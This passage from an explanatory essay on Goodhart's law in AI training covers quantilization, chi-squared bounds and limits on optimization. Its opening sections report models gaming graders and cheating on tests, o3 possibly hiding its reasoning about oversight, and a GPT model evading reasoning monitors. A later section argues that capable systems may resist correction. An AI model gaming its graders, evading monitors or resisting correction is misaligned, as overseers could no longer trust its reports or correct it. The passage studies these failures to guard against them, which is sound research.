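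To check the method, they applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit its tests. Its gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap rose much less in a second model that seemed to have learned less thoroughly how to cheat. The unmodified model's 33-point gap shows that sensitivity to graders is a matter of degree, even in a model that nobody has trained to cheat.

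This is the best available evidence against blind search as a full explanation. The two copies had the same history of rewards and differed only in what they had read about graders, so a habit formed by past scores would have produced the same behaviour in both. The result doesn't show how often such beliefs cause cheating in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the beliefs and chose tasks where they would matter. It also doesn't show that the models have a long-term plan. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their measure doesn't distinguish the two.

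In the forum discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that Anthropic's Claude Opus behaves as if it were obeying an overpowering urge, because telling it that its behaviour fails to satisfy the user hardly changes that behaviour. One of the researchers behind the contrastive test replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. Both could be right about different models, since the published test covered o3 and two open models but not Claude.

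Blind search could also produce this understanding. If models that reason about their graders score slightly higher in training, selection will favour that kind of reasoning, just as weeding favoured grass that looked like rice. OpenAI suggests that heavy training of capable models may tend to select for such reasoning. A single system could then move from Goodhart's curse to the adversarial effect during training, without any change in the score or in the developers' intentions.

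Selection can also change the evidence used to judge a model. After o3's later training, reasoning about oversight in the falsified-records test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model had started to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing its reasoning down. For the same reason, METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring and would worry more if a later model showed much less of it. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

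## How can one tell the effects apart, and how hard should one optimize?

A player's high score doesn't show how much of it is error, so Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends checking with a second test that played no part in choosing him. The average drop from the first score to the second shows how much was error. In the earlier example, players drafted on a score of 4.6 averaged about 2.3 on the second test.

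The second test works only to the extent that its errors are uncorrelated with the first test's. If the two tests' errors have correlation r, the second test reveals only a fraction 1 − r of the real shortfall. With r = 0.5, the drafted players average 3.4 on the second test, and the team concludes that it overrated them by a little over one point, when the real figure is 2.3.

If r is 1, the second test confirms the inflated score. Suppose the second test predicts ability from arm span. The one player in a million whose condition made him enormously tall probably has enormous arms too, so both tests give him a 10 and neither shows that he can't run. A trial game would show it. The reward models that all favoured longer answers had a similar shared error.

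The second test also stops being a fair check once the team selects on it. Suppose ten players all scored 4.6 on the first test, and the team drafts the one who does best on the second. On average, his second score is 4.2 and his ability is 2.9. That is still better than the average ability of 2.3 expected from the first test alone, but the team now needs a third test to learn how good he is.

### Which effect caused the shortfall?

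Among ordinary players in this example, the second score rises by half a point on average for each point of the first score. If normally distributed noise is the only problem, the winners of larger searches will, on average, stay on the line that describes ordinary players. The team can therefore search among 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates and compare the winners' average second scores with that line. If the averages fall below it, there is another cause, but that could still be independent noise with heavy tails or unequal spread.

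If the winners average less than the baseline, independent noise can't be the explanation, but the team needs enough winners to be sure that the average really is lower. In the example, the second scores of best-of-ten winners have a standard deviation of about 1.3. If their true average were half a point below the baseline, the team would need about 27 winners for the difference to reach two standard errors.

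Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the same dividing line to define reward hacking. It occurs when a proxy correlated with the true goal in the original system's behaviour, but optimizing for the proxy produces a system that does worse on that goal than the original. In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The optimized cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moves faster while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

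Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so this system has left the reference distribution. The proof that independent error can't push the goal below the baseline covers only selection among cases from that distribution. If the goal falls below the baseline during training, the errors could have depended on the goal all along, or training could have reached situations that never arose under the original system, and neither of these is the regressional effect.

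If the winners are still above the baseline, the team can check whether the error depends on ability by looking at ordinary players whose two scores differ widely. Subtracting one score from the other cancels out ability and leaves only the difference between the errors. If the first test occasionally makes huge errors at random, the players with the widest gaps will have average ability. If those players are mostly weak, the error depends on ability. This check avoids Berkson's paradox because the players weren't selected for high scores, but the sample has to include some of the huge errors.

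To detect an adversary, the team can change the selection rule and see whether the errors change with it. In the earlier example, an academy inflated the scores of weak players to just above the announced threshold. Average ability would otherwise rise steadily with the score, but the inflated scores make it dip just above the threshold, and the dip moves when the team announces a new threshold. Højmark and colleagues applied the same idea to AI models by changing what the models believed about their graders. Finding no change is weaker evidence, because the adversary may not have heard about the new rule or may be waiting for a better opportunity.

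### Testing the winners

A clean sample of ordinary players can't rule out an extremal effect, but the team can learn much more from the same number of careful tests by testing winners instead.

Suppose the team runs 30 separate searches of 100,000 candidates each and gives only the 30 winners a trial game. If one player in a million has a score of 10 and an ability of −10, each search has about a 10 percent chance of including such a player, who then wins the search. The team therefore has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. To have the same chance with randomly chosen players, it would need three million trial games.

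The result applies only to searches of that size. A type of player that occurs once in a hundred million would probably not appear in the 30 trials, but would probably win a search of a billion candidates. The method also works only if a bad winner does no lasting damage during the trial.

### Under noise alone

When noise is the only problem and all scores are equally noisy, the team should pick the candidate with the highest score and correct that score by Bayesian shrinkage, unless the noise has heavy tails. Garrabrant adds that a team with several proxies available should choose one that correlates more tightly with the goal. Halving the variance of the error from 1 to 0.5 raises the ability of a best-of-1,000 winner from 2.3 to 2.6. A larger search would need about 6,500 candidates for the same improvement.

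### Quantilization

For the extremal effect, Garrabrant recommends regularization, such as the KL penalty, or quantilization. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilization as a safer alternative to maximizing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post, defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that picks a random action from the top fraction q of a base distribution, ranked by score. If the base distribution is the reference distribution and q = 0.01, the team picks a player at random from the top 1 percent.

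This makes each player in the top 1 percent 100 times as likely to be drafted as under a random pick and gives everyone else no chance. For any loss C that is never negative, therefore,

E[C after selection] ≤ E[C] / q.

A player picked at random from the top fraction q loses the team at most 1/q times as many points on average as one picked at random from all players. The two averages differ by exactly that factor when all the losses fall in the top fraction. If one player in a million loses the team 10 points, a random pick loses 0.00001 points on average, and a pick with q = 0.01 loses at most 0.001. This limit holds even if the team doesn't know who the bad player is or why he is bad.

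Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because it never multiplies any player's chance of being selected by more than n. The next table shows the results of both rules for the earlier population, in which one player in a million has a score of 10 and an ability of −10, and the rest have independent normal noise.

| Top fraction q | Average V with quantilization | Candidates n = 1/q | Average V with best-of-n |
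|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 100 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 1,000 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.7 | 10,000 | 2.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9 | 100,000 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −10 | 1,000,000 | −5.1 |

At mild settings, quantilization does slightly better than best-of-n when both have the same limit on losses. At the strongest setting it does worse, because the top millionth is all bad players. The protection therefore comes from stopping early, and drawing at random from the top adds little.

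Another forum post, *Explained simply quantilizers*, suggests setting q according to one's tolerance for risk. The team also needs to know the average loss among ordinary cases. As before, if a check of 10,000 players finds no bad ones, up to about 3 in 10,000 could still be bad. If they are that common and all score at the top, picking from the top 1 percent gives an average ability of about 1.5, while picking from the top 1 in 1,000 gives about −1.3. On this evidence, a q between 0.01 and 0.02 gives the best worst case. But this assumes that no player can set the team back more than about 10 points, which the sample can't show.

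*When to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust a reference distribution of human behaviour. People may overlook some failures when they write a reward, but they should at least account for the mistakes they often make themselves. The failures they omit would then be rare in the reference distribution, and quantilization keeps them fairly rare. But if ordinary behaviour leads to a disaster one time in a hundred, the disaster could happen every time with a q of 0.01.

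A team might also discard the highest scores. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* explains that a quantilizer maximizes a lower bound on the true goal by staying close to the reference distribution, and that cutting off the top can do better if the proxy gets worse quickly at high scores. In the table, discarding scores above 8 would solve the problem, but that cutoff would not remove bad players who score 5, so the team would need to know roughly where the proxy fails.

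Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. If an agent quantilizes with q = 0.1 at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become ten billion times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to such sequences and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes the harms are independent. Ten harmless-looking steps that together cause a disaster would violate that kind of assumption.

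### A bound that doesn't need independence

Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence, χ², to measure how far selection has moved from the reference distribution. χ² is the average of (w − 1)² over the reference distribution, where w is the factor by which selection multiplies a case's probability.

Suppose the error X averages zero in the reference distribution and has a standard deviation of σ. After selection, its average is E[wX], which equals E[(w − 1)X] because E[X] is zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

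E[X after selection] ≤ σ√χ².

The goal V is the score U minus the error X, so after selection the average goal is at least the average score minus σ√χ². This holds however the error depends on the goal.

For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is about 499 for n = 1,000. The table uses normally distributed scores, where goal and error are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1.

| Candidates (n) | Winner's score U | Largest possible average error | Guaranteed V | V if the error is independent noise |
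|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 7.0 | −3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 22.3 | −17.8 | 2.3 |

The guarantee is best at four candidates and drops below the baseline at 13. Beyond that, the bound allows the extremal effect, in which the error is small for almost all players but very large for the few the search favours.

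A better proxy extends the useful range. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the goal stays above the baseline as long as the winner's score, in standard deviations, is greater than √((1 − r²)χ²), where r is the correlation between proxy and goal in the reference distribution. In the table, r is 0.71. With r = 0.9, the guarantee lasts until n is about 57, and a best-of-1,000 search needs an r of about 0.99.

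*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) calculates the exact worst case over all goals that have correlation r with the proxy. This raises the guarantee for four candidates from 0.32 to 0.39. But the guarantee still falls below the baseline at the same number of candidates as before, so the more exact calculation doesn't justify searching harder.

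The bound doesn't assume independence, but using it requires knowing σ, which rare cases can dominate. If one player in a million has an error of 10,000, such players add 100 to the variance, and a sample of 10,000 players would include none of them 99 times out of 100. The bound also fails if the optimized system does things that the original system never did. Liu and colleagues point out that nothing then limits how badly the system can do on the true goal. They also know of no principled way to choose r when the true goal is hidden.

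### The chi-squared penalty in practice

Laidlaw and colleagues turn their bound into a training method that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². This penalizes answers that were very rare before optimization much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier construction, a KL penalty failed because the system gave absurdly high-scoring answers only once in 10,000 times. The KL divergence there is 0.003, while χ² is about ten billion.

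One can also measure how far a system diverges from the original across all the situations it reaches, whereas the usual penalty compares only the choices it makes in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a system made choices close to the original's, giving slightly less insulin at each step, but patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in four of the five tasks. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands. Both penalties apply to the situations reached, though this makes no difference for the language model.

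| Task | Original system | No penalty | χ² penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.3 | −57.4 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599 | −47.6 | −48.9 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −10.7 | −10.2 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 | 16.9 | 16.8 |

Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the original system's in every task. Either penalty prevented this, and which one was used mattered much less. The researchers chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which, as Liu and colleagues note, developers can't do when the true reward is unknown.

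Liu and colleagues found that systems trained by this method still visited some situations that the original system rarely reached, because the network that estimated the divergence was undertrained. Training it more reduced the problem. Their own method, which trains against the worst-case goal, had better worst-case results and similar true rewards.

A guarantee can also be too cautious to allow any improvement. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct examples in which some system beats the original on both the proxy and the goal, but the bound never rises above the original's performance. Someone relying only on the bound would keep the original system.

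### Relying on a prior

*Embedded Agency* extends its Bayesian advice to the extremal effect. In principle, someone whose probabilities cover the possible failures well enough can choose the option with the highest expected value without separately limiting the search.

The condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose the team thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a strange kind of player exists, making up one in a million players, with scores that average 10 and have a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary players score around 10 so rarely that someone who does is about a thousand times more likely to be strange than ordinary. If the team thought there was only a 1 in 100,000 chance that the strange kind existed, the odds would still be about even.

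The team must also have a view about how good the strange players are. If it thinks they all have an ability of −10, it will avoid anyone who scores 10. If it thinks abilities of −10 and 10 are equally likely, it will expect a player who scores 10 to have an ability of about 0. If it has never considered strange players, it will expect an ability of 5 and draft the player.

*Embedded Agency* also doubts that we can trust a prior to account for the problems with proposals that a search has optimized to look good under it. A strong search can find options whose expected value is high only because the prior doesn't account for their flaws. The proxy is then the team's own expectation, and its error is whatever the prior left out. Human judges have the same weakness, so copying human judgment perfectly wouldn't remove it. The Bayesian answer therefore works better when people can list the ways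 an option might fail, as they can with a known medical condition, than when a search produces options nobody has imagined.

### Secrecy and simple measures

A team can protect its measure from adversaries by keeping it secret. In the earlier example, the academy wasted its effort if it guessed too low a threshold. Garrabrant thinks secrecy may work when the adversaries are people, for example when a company doesn't tell employees how it evaluates them, but he doubts that it would work against a superintelligent adversary. Some models already reason about how a hidden grader works, which supports his doubt.

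His other suggestion is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that an adversary has no room to influence the result. Suppose someone has a complicated goal that includes going to Mars. A complicated search might return a plan to build a superintelligence that gets people to Mars and then kills them. If the proxy is simply to reach Mars as fast as possible, such a plan may lose to one that spends no time on the adversary's aims.

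This is the opposite of quantilization. Garrabrant expects the fastest plan to involve accelerations that people can't survive and nanobots that never switch off, so the extremal effect would still be fatal.

Mild selection gives some protection against adversaries too, as long as they control only a small share of the candidates. If the academy has tampered with a fraction ε of all players, those players make up at most ε/q of a quantilizer's choices. With 100 tampered players in a million and q = 0.01, this limit is 1 percent. The protection disappears if the adversary can supply as many candidates as it likes. An AI system that works against its evaluator can do this, because it produces all the answers itself.

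### Should developers limit optimization in general?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. They start from two sources of error that no developer can remove. Training never produces exactly the system that the objective describes, because models, data and computing time are finite, and the objective never fully captures what people want.

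They then use the results of El-Mhamdi and his co-authors, which suggest that strong optimization may worsen performance on the true goal if the error has a heavier tail than the goal. They think this is likely for general-purpose systems because the proxy leaves so many aspects of behaviour unconstrained. Nobody can check this, since nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so developers can't know in advance when further optimization will start to do harm.

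The last step is why they want a limit before anyone sees a decline. A system can reach almost any final goal more easily if it stays switched on and acquires resources, so they expect a capable system to resist correction. The developers might then be unable to reverse the decline by the time they noticed it.

The step about tails is weaker than they suggest, and they acknowledge that they have proven the results only for particular families of distributions. As earlier examples showed, the goal can fall below the baseline only if error and goal are linked, and in that case even light-tailed error can make it fall. Such links are common enough, for instance through competition for resources, that the argument does not need the claim about tails.

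Unavoidable error in a proxy doesn't mean that optimizing it will usually fail severely. Every basketball draft relies on an imperfect proxy, and most drafts don't need a limit on optimization. In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, every proxy differed from the goal, but performance on the goal declined in only about a fifth of cases. That share depended on the simulated worlds they chose.

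Maier and colleagues also treat stopping training early as one source of the gap between objective and behaviour, and later recommend it as a remedy. The two claims are compatible because a system that falls short of a flawed objective may be safer as a result. This means that some errors on their list can offset others.

The claim that nobody can find the breaking point in advance holds for ordinary data. But people who can't define a good answer can often tell whether a particular answer is good, so developers can increase optimization pressure in steps and have people check the top-scoring answers at each step. This doesn't work if people can't judge the results, if the system behaves differently during tests, or if a single failure would be irreversible. The case for a fixed limit on optimization is strongest in those situations.

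If nobody knows where the breaking point is, it is unclear where to put the limit. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. There is little evidence for restricting capacity. When Gao and colleagues optimized models of two sizes against the same kind of proxy, performance on the goal peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

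Quantilization and the chi-squared bound avoid this difficulty because they limit the distance from the reference distribution, which developers can at least estimate. But they can be very conservative. Even with a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, the chi-squared bound stops guaranteeing a gain after about 57 candidates. Coste and colleagues searched up to 12,500 candidates and had trouble finding any decline until they corrupted the training labels. A developer who can test the selected candidates and undo mistakes has good reason to search well beyond the guaranteed range. If a single bad selection could do irreparable damage, the guaranteed range is the better guide, but only if the original system's behaviour is safe.
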